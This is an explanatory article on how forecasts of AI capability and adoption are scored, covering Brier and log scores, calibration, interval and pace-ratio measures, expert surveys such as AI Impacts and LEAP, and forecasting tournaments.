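# How forecasts of AI capability and multi-agent deployment are made and checked

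## What a forecast about AI states, and how it is scored

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, or what will change as a result. Laboratories plan research around such forecasts, investors invest based on them, and governments use them to decide how soon to prepare.

Most methods for checking forecasts come from meteorology, where a forecaster states a chance of rain and learns within a day whether it rained. Forecasters of AI usually wait much longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of forecasts whose dates have passed among the field's main weaknesses. Language models drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and the researchers checked it.

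### Four kinds of target

People who seem to disagree about the future of AI are often forecasting different things. The narrowest target is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Cybench, for example, consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. The AI Digest's yearly survey collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares those forecasts with the results. The best Cybench score was 35% when people made their forecasts. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual best score was 82%.

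A forecast of a benchmark score can be checked only if someone runs the test and publishes the result. Many respondents expected AI companies to be reluctant to report high scores on hacking tasks, which is probably one reason the Cybench forecasts were low. The final RE-Bench figure came from one model's results on five of the benchmark's seven open-ended machine-learning problems. Epoch AI thinks two rival models would plausibly have scored higher if anyone had evaluated them.

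A capability milestone is broader. It is the arrival of a system that can do some large class of work. The best known is "high-level machine intelligence", whose definition varies. The AI Digest took it to mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older definition, which Sarma and colleagues trace to a 2016 survey, requires only that machines do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. An "automated coder", a system that could take over all programming, is a narrower milestone. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

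Other forecasts are about the number of AI agents or multi-agent systems in use. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only gives one answer. Given a fault report, an agent might read the code, edit a file, run the tests and try again. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that pass work or messages to one another. For example, one agent might draft a plan, another write the code, and a third review it and send it back. Ten thousand agents that each serve a separate customer are not a multi-agent system. A count of agents can also mislead when people direct much of what the agents do. In January 2026 a social network called Moltbook drew wide attention for having more than a million AI agents, but Sarma and colleagues recount that security researchers then found humans were directing most of the activity.

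Finally, a forecast can concern an effect on the world, such as revenue, employment, productivity or public opinion. These effects may come long after the capabilities that cause them. Sarma and colleagues point to the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. They also note that software spreads far faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the old lag may not hold for AI. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could still both be right.

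### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast about AI can be scored if it states a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are the rules, written beforehand, for deciding how the question is settled. "AI agents will soon transform office work" can't be scored because it has none of these. An invented forecast that could be scored is "By 31 December 2027, a named annual survey will find that at least 30% of firms with more than 1,000 employees use a multi-agent system; probability 40%." Its resolution criteria are a source, a threshold and a definition of what counts. A forecast of a quantity gives a range instead of a single probability, such as "between 15% and 45%, with 80% confidence".

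Many prominent forecasts lack some of these parts, so other people have to supply them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, restates it precisely enough to be proved true or false, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. That estimate applies to Redwood's wording, so someone who reads "powerful" more loosely could reasonably give a higher number without disagreeing about the facts.

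Carefully written criteria can still fail when circumstances change. One AI Digest question was whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question closed without an answer and did not affect anyone's score. The revenue question had a different problem. It was about annualized revenue (the current rate of income, scaled up to a year), which some respondents may have confused with total revenue for the year. The form also gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion for three companies combined, based on OpenAI numbers from August 2024. Using a December figure for OpenAI would have brought the total to about $6.4 billion.

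Making a forecast question precise enough to check can also make it slightly different from what people wanted to know. "Human-level AI" has no obvious test, so a forecasting platform that asks about it must choose criteria that somebody can verify. Sarma and colleagues argue that the resulting definition is narrower and therefore easier to meet, so dates on such platforms are probably earlier than dates from surveys with broader definitions.

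### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities p₁ to p_N for N events. Write oᵢ = 1 if event i happens and oᵢ = 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened:

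Log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

As with the Brier score, a log score of zero is perfect and lower is better. The two scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. When an event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is 0.81 for a forecast of 90% and only slightly higher, 0.98, for a forecast of 99%. The log penalty doubles between those forecasts, from 2.3 to 4.6, and is infinite for a forecast of 100%.

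Published scores need to be read with care because conventions vary. The formula in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) flips the sign so that higher is better, but most recent work treats lower as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

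Brier worried that forecasters would write down whatever scored well instead of what they believed. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to score better by doing this, and strictly proper if reporting anything other than their true belief makes their expected score worse. Both formulas above are strictly proper.

To see why, take someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and wonders whether to write 71%. Under the Brier score, the extra point brings a small gain if the event happens and a larger loss if it does not, because squared errors grow faster the bigger they already are. At 70% the loss is 7/3 times the gain (a rate of 1.4 against 0.6), and the gain is 7/3 times as likely. The two cancel exactly, so there is nothing to win by moving. In general, if q is the true belief and p the stated probability, the expected penalty is

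q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty the forecaster cannot remove. The term (p − q)² is the added penalty for stating a probability p that differs from one's belief q, and it is zero only when p = q. When q = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest forecast of 70%, 0.25 for a forecast of 90%, and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

Scoring a forecast by its plain distance from the outcome seems plausible but fails this test. The same person expects a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the best strategy is to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score, which works this way, intuitively appealing but improper.

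Here is an invented example with two forecasters, Anna and Ben, and one question for each kind of target.

| Event by the end of the year | Happened? | Anna | Ben | Anna's squared error | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model scores 80% on a coding benchmark | Yes | 50% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| A named panel agrees that an automated coder exists | No | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
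| A named survey finds multi-agent systems in 30% of large firms | No | 50% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Revenue of three AI companies passes a set sum | Yes | 50% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | | 0.25 | 0.225 |

Ben wins narrowly, and he also wins on the log score, 0.61 to 0.69. But the totals don't show that the two forecasters did well at different things.

### Calibration and discrimination

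Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Anna is perfectly calibrated because she gave four events 50% each and two of them happened, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which two. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Ben has this ability, since the events he gave 90% and 80% happened and the ones he gave 70% and 60% did not. But his probabilities were too high overall, averaging 75% when only half the events happened. If he had lowered each one by 25 points, to 65%, 55%, 45% and 35%, his Brier score would have fallen from 0.225 to about 0.16.

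With more questions, one can measure calibration and discrimination separately. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, saying 80% to fifty of them and 20% to the other fifty, and that 35 events from the 80% group happen and 15 from the 20% group. The overall rate is 50%, so a forecaster who knew only that rate would score 0.25. The two groups' actual rates were 70% and 30%, each 20 points from the average, and this discrimination lowers the score by 0.2² = 0.04. The stated probabilities were each 10 points too extreme, and this miscalibration raises the score by 0.1² = 0.01. The result is 0.22, the same as the Brier formula gives. Brier found a similar pattern in a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but he concluded that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

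Four questions are too few to show much about either property. If the revenue figure had fallen just short, Ben would have scored 0.375 and Anna would have won easily. When events of some type happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, while chance moves the difference on any one question by much more than that. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. Questions about AI are far from independent, since one strong new model can raise several benchmark scores in the same week. Epoch AI notes that performance on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tends to move together.

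### Scoring numbers and ranges

Many AI forecasts are quantities, and when a quantity grows by multiples, the error should be measured as a ratio rather than a difference. The median respondent to the AI Digest expected the three companies' annualized revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. The median respondent also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.625% did. It makes no sense to compare an error of $14.4 billion with an error of 1.4 percentage points. Error on a log scale, ln(outcome/forecast), makes the two comparable because it measures ratios. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and the forecast of public concern was too high by a factor of 3.2. On this scale, a forecast of half the true value is as wrong as a forecast of double. Log error suits revenue, computing power or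 numbers of agents. It suits benchmark percentages less well because they cannot go above 100, so people generally use percentage points for those.

A single-number forecast doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. If the forecaster gives a range, the simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. In a large set of 80% intervals, about 80% should contain the outcome, with roughly 10% of outcomes below the range and 10% above. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested language models on forecasting events in a simulated strategy game, where the outcomes are available immediately. When the models forecast a civilization's treasury at the longest forecast horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile, where only about 10% should have, so the forecasts greatly understated the chance of low outcomes.

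Coverage alone is easy to cheat, since a very wide interval nearly always contains the answer. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses. They generally advise making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as calibration allows.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to a whole distribution. The distribution gives a probability that the outcome will be at or below each possible value. Once the outcome is known, each of those statements is true or false, so it has a squared error like any yes-or-no forecast. The CRPS adds up these squared errors over all the values. It is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 80%. A single-number forecast of 70% has a CRPS of 10 points. A forecast spread evenly between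 50% and 90%, also centred on 70%, has a CRPS of 5.8, because it gave some probability to results near 80%. If the result had been exactly 70%, the single-number forecast would have scored 0 and the spread-out one 3.3. In practice, forecasters don't write down a full distribution. Lee and colleagues ask for five points on it (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles) and compute the score from those.

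### The pace ratio

A detailed scenario contains dozens of numerical predictions, and readers mostly want to know whether actual progress is ahead of them or behind. The pace ratio measures this by dividing the progress that occurred by the progress forecast for the same period. If a benchmark score is 20%, the forecast for a year later is 60%, and the actual score then is 46%, the ratio is 26/40, or 0.65. A ratio of 1 means progress matched the forecast, and 2 means it was twice as fast. If the ratio stayed at 0.65, a development forecast to take 12 months would take about 18.

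AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) applies this method to AI 2027, the group's own scenario for the years 2025 to 2027, and finds a ratio of about 0.65 overall. Averages by category lie between 0.58 and 0.66, but over individual predictions the mean is 0.75 and the median 0.84, largely because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. The group prefers the category figure because it considers computing power less central to how capable the systems are, which seems a fair judgement but one that affects the result.

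The pace ratio also depends on the starting value. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, the median AI Digest forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The ratio is 0.78 if measured from the 55% on the original form, and 0.56 if measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 model had reached by the time the organisers updated the form. The choice of scale also changes the ratio. For revenue, starting from $4.7 billion, it is 2.3 in dollars and 1.5 on a log scale. A pace ratio is useful only if it is reported with its starting value, scale and method of averaging.

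### Why a score needs a baseline

Whether a Brier score is good depends on how often the questions resolve yes. If only 5 in every 100 do, someone who knows nothing except that rate can answer 5% to everything and score 0.0475, which is slightly better than a score of 0.05. Brier made the same comparison in his original example, where the forecaster clearly knew more than how often it rained. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the best possible constant forecast, 30% every time, would have scored 0.42.

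Statisticians express this comparison as a skill score. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's, so 1 is perfect, 0 matches the baseline and a negative number is worse than the baseline. The rain forecasts have a skill score of 0.55. Ben's skill score, measured against a constant 50%, is 0.10. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when based on a proper scoring rule, though with the Brier score, forecasters have less opportunity to game the skill score as the number of questions grows.

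The natural baselines for AI forecasts are "no change" and "the trend continues", and the same forecasters can look good against one and bad against the other. On revenue, "no change" from $4.7 billion would have been too low by a factor of 6.5, so the AI Digest respondents, who missed by a factor of 1.9, did much better than that baseline. They did not clearly beat the trend. Epoch AI reports that many respondents assumed growth of two to three times a year. Applied to the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, that growth gives $12.8 to $19.2 billion, too low by a factor of 2.4 to 1.6. The median forecast is in the middle of that range, so the respondents did about as well as they would have by extending the trend. On public concern, they did worse than "no change". The figure had been between 0.38% and 0.45%, depending on which months are averaged, and either number was closer to the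 eventual 0.625% than the forecast of 2%.

Baselines also guard against unfair comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions. In the simulated game, the average Brier score of the same nine models rose from 0.205 at the shortest range to 0.264 at the longest, where the questions were harder. A forecaster who sticks to easy questions can therefore look better than one who takes on harder ones. A fair comparison requires either a shared set of questions or an adjustment for difficulty. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of how well AI systems forecast real events, adjusts for difficulty. According to Epoch AI, a score of 50% on its index corresponds to an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect.

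### The kinds of evidence

These tools suit some kinds of evidence better than others. AI researchers answering surveys give dates that are mostly decades away, so for now readers can do little more than compare the answers across years and question wordings. Tournaments and yearly prediction rounds use precise questions that resolve sooner, so Brier scores and the CRPS suit them well. Forecasters who extrapolate from past benchmark scores, or from time horizons (the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes with a stated probability), can first test their method on past data. Models and scenarios give dates for milestones, which researchers can track with a pace ratio. Researchers can run experiments to check claims that AI reasoning will break down at a certain point, or that several agents outperform one. Industry analysts forecast how many agents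 firms will use, and the quality of the count matters as much as the quality of the forecast. Company records and field trials show what happens when people use the systems for real work. Because many of these forecasts rely on benchmarks, auditors have also begun to check the benchmarks.

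## Surveys of AI experts

One way to forecast AI is to ask the people who build and study it, because they know things about it that outsiders don't. Researchers call this expert elicitation. It can address questions that no benchmark covers, such as when machines will be able to do every job. But the results depend heavily on whom the organisers invite, how they word the questions and how they combine the replies.

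### From individual answers to a single date

Survey organisers first choose a panel. They can invite everyone who meets a rule, such as having published at a leading conference, or they can pick people individually. A rule leaves less room for favouritism, but most people invited this way will not respond. Hand-picked panels reflect the organisers' idea of who counts as an expert.

To learn how sure each person is, survey organisers can fix the probabilities and ask for years ("by what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance?"), or fix the years and ask for probabilities. For quantities, they ask for quantiles. A 25th percentile of 9% means the person sees a one in four chance that the result will be below 9%. An analyst can then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and read off a probability for any year. The AI Impacts surveys, described below, use a gamma distribution, which gives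 no probability to past dates and has a long tail into the future.

The analyst still has to combine the people. Suppose three experts give these chances that some milestone will have arrived by each date:

| | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| Expert B | 15% | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Expert C | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 22% | 47% | 58% | 81% |
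| Median | 15% | 50% | 70% | 95% |

The experts' forecasts reach 50% in 2030, 2040 and 2100. The median of those years is 2040 and the mean is 2057. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a curve that crosses 50% in about 2043. If Expert C's year moved from 2100 to 2300, the median would stay at 2040 and the averaged curve would cross 50% in about 2045, but the mean year would jump to 2123. If Expert C answered "never", the mean year would be undefined. AI Impacts averages the fitted curves.

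The choice between mean and median matters just as much for a single probability. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3%, higher than the median of 10%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was a rerun of a 2016 survey, and both went to people who had recently published at two major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all the questions.

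AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the details. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

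The best-known question concerns high-level machine intelligence, in the stricter sense that covers every task. In 2016 the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. The later rounds gave earlier dates:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
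| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight of those years had passed by 2024, and the other 19 came from the forecast date moving earlier. Most of that shift came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. It may partly reflect who answered, since each round drew a new sample and the later ones covered more venues.

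An older survey suggests that expectations have moved further than the dates alone show. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report that the median expert surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050. That is close to today's 2042, but the survey used the older, easier definition, which covers only most professions.

The last column of the table is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably also do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close, but in the latest round they are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but suspect that differences in definition and wording explain part of it. Respondents may think of priests, athletes and judges when asked about "all occupations"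 and of software when asked about "every task".

Between 2022 and 2024, the forecast for occupations moved 66 years earlier and the forecast for tasks moved 17 years earlier. Neither forecast seems to reflect a stable belief among the experts. The direction of change is probably more informative than the dates, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant and both forecasts moved earlier.

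Respondents also forecast narrower milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports a combined forecast of at least a 50% chance that AI will be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. It reports the same for writing a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a popular musician. The 2028 date is about two decades earlier than the date in the headline forecast.

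### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts whom the Institute chose as the kind of people policymakers would consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts on general questions, and about 1,400 members of the public. It sends out new questions roughly every month.

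For most questions LEAP reports the median across people of each person's own median. This gives a stable central figure but hides a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. To measure the full uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues combine everyone's forecast into one distribution. Its variance has two parts:

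total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

Across the questions, the first part made up 49% of the total uncertainty and the second 51%, so a chart that shows only the spread of the experts' medians leaves out about half of it.

When researchers survey the same people again, a change in who replied can't explain a change in the average answer. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters used a ten-point scale to forecast how important AI will be by 2040. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are small for nine months in which AI advanced quickly.

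The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports LEAP's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the same spring survey. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, a majority of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

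The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%, which is the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century multiplied by 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, when the conditional chance is 62.5%.

LEAP's definition is demanding, but the AI Impacts definition is in important ways more so, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's date should therefore be earlier, yet it is later than 2042 even before adjusting for the condition. The difference must come from something other than the definition, such as who answered, how the question was phrased, or the requirement that a majority of the panel agree.

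A looser definition than LEAP's produces very different answers. A Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026 defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the field, but few people could believe that a system meeting LEAP's definition exists today.

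### Asking the panel to predict itself

One of LEAP's first questions described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress for 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The Institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

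The share of votes an expert predicts for an outcome doesn't reveal how likely she thinks that outcome is. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. A colleague who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 26% of the panel to exaggerate and choose "rapid", would give the same answer.

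After outside readers pointed out the error, the Institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It had asked about panellists' choices so that the forecast could be scored, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The correction can't fix answers from people who misread the question, which ran to more than three pages. At least one superforecaster admitted to having answered as if it asked for a probability, and others probably did too.

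Critics also objected that even the slow scenario had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, which left no suitable option for someone who expected less. LEAP's later AGI question avoids the first problem by asking for the probability of a definite event, namely that more than half of the panel will agree. It still relies on the panel's judgement.

### Near-term forecasts and what happened

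Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but a few near-term forecasts can already be compared with results. One is a late 2025 forecast of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and the Institute concluded that the experts were substantially underestimating progress.

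The miss is real, but the benchmark has only 15 problems, as a reader of the Institute's post noted. The leading models had each solved one, though not all the same one, and GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. With so few problems, that score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, and a fresh set could easily produce a lower one. The question will still resolve at 33% or higher because it counts the best result.

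The spring 2026 survey asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon on software tasks that any AI model would reach at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The horizons are measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the longest horizon had risen by 84% of the increase the experts forecast for the whole period.

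The experts also gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. This answer is consistent with their other one only if progress slows sharply after 2026. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a factor of 2.3, within about eight months, but they allowed at least three years for it to grow from 3.4 to 8 hours, a factor of 2.4. The two medians may come from different people. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

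The panel may also have been too cautious about AI's forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in LEAP results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Matching superforecasters is short of beating them, but it happened before any of the three median dates.

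Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even the tie. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from one exercise in 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a new human round. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, uses current human forecasts and also finds humans and AI systems close. Ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce.

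The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

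Recent surveys will be harder to check because many of their questions call for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, and people can observe only one of those scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a survey from June and July 2026 that consists mostly of such questions. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with a recent trend of about 2%. An exception is the forecast that American chatbot users in 2026 would demand about $450 on average to give up AI for a month, which researchers could test now by surveying users.

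### How much the experts' answers are worth

The most familiar objection to these surveys is that the respondents may not be representative. Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply, and Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. There is also a bias in the other direction. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its researchers. The leaders of those companies, at least, expect much faster progress than the typical LEAP expert.

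AI Impacts checked for response bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This reduces the concern about bias, but people with strong views on AI's future may still have been more likely to respond. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Changing the mix of professions would therefore barely change the medians. Adding many more people from the leading companies might still change them, since they made up only about a quarter of the industry group.

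A second worry is that experts may put too little effort into their answers. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which had 18 questions in total, so they spent about seven minutes on a typical question, which is short for a forecast about the economy in 2040. They did, however, have to explain their forecasts, and their written reasons averaged 92 words. Murphy and colleagues also compared members of the public who had good forecasting records with those who had poor ones, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. Carelessness may therefore add more noise than bias, although the test didn't cover the experts.

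The experts' low numbers more likely came from expecting recent progress to slow down than from poor forecasting skill, which is separate from knowing how AI works. If skill were the main reason, superforecasters should have done clearly better. They mostly agreed with the experts, and their forecast for time horizons at the end of 2026 was only six minutes longer. The Institute also found that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks in its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

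None of these checks covers the long-range dates that expert surveys are best known for. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute lists as an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks. The Institute expects to learn more as the tournament's 2030 questions resolve.

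## Forecasting tournaments and yearly prediction rounds

Questions in tournaments and yearly prediction rounds cover the next few months or years. Enough of them have now resolved to compare the forecasters with one another and with simple rules such as predicting no change.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward gave participants a reason to share useful information, which they would do better to keep to themselves in a contest scored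 on accuracy alone.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

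Simple rules were harder to beat. Individual forecasters did no better than predicting "no change" or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

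AI capabilities did not change slowly. The table shows how much probability each group had given to four AI results that came about.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
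| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The log scores average 1.6 for the experts and 2.6 for the superforecasters, so the experts were clearly less wrong. It is uncertain how much this proves, because the four results are closely related. Better mathematical reasoning improves both MATH scores and Olympiad results, for example, and the four results may therefore reflect only one or two surprises.

The experts did better on AI, but the superforecasters tied with them overall by doing better in other areas, including climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters expected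 less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. The overall tie is therefore a poor guide to which group to ask about AI.

One of the tournament's questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

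The AI Digest recruited a different group, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI reports that half of the 421 respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most had worked on or studied AI, but few for more than five years. One would expect this group, more than most, to overestimate a year of AI progress.

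| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
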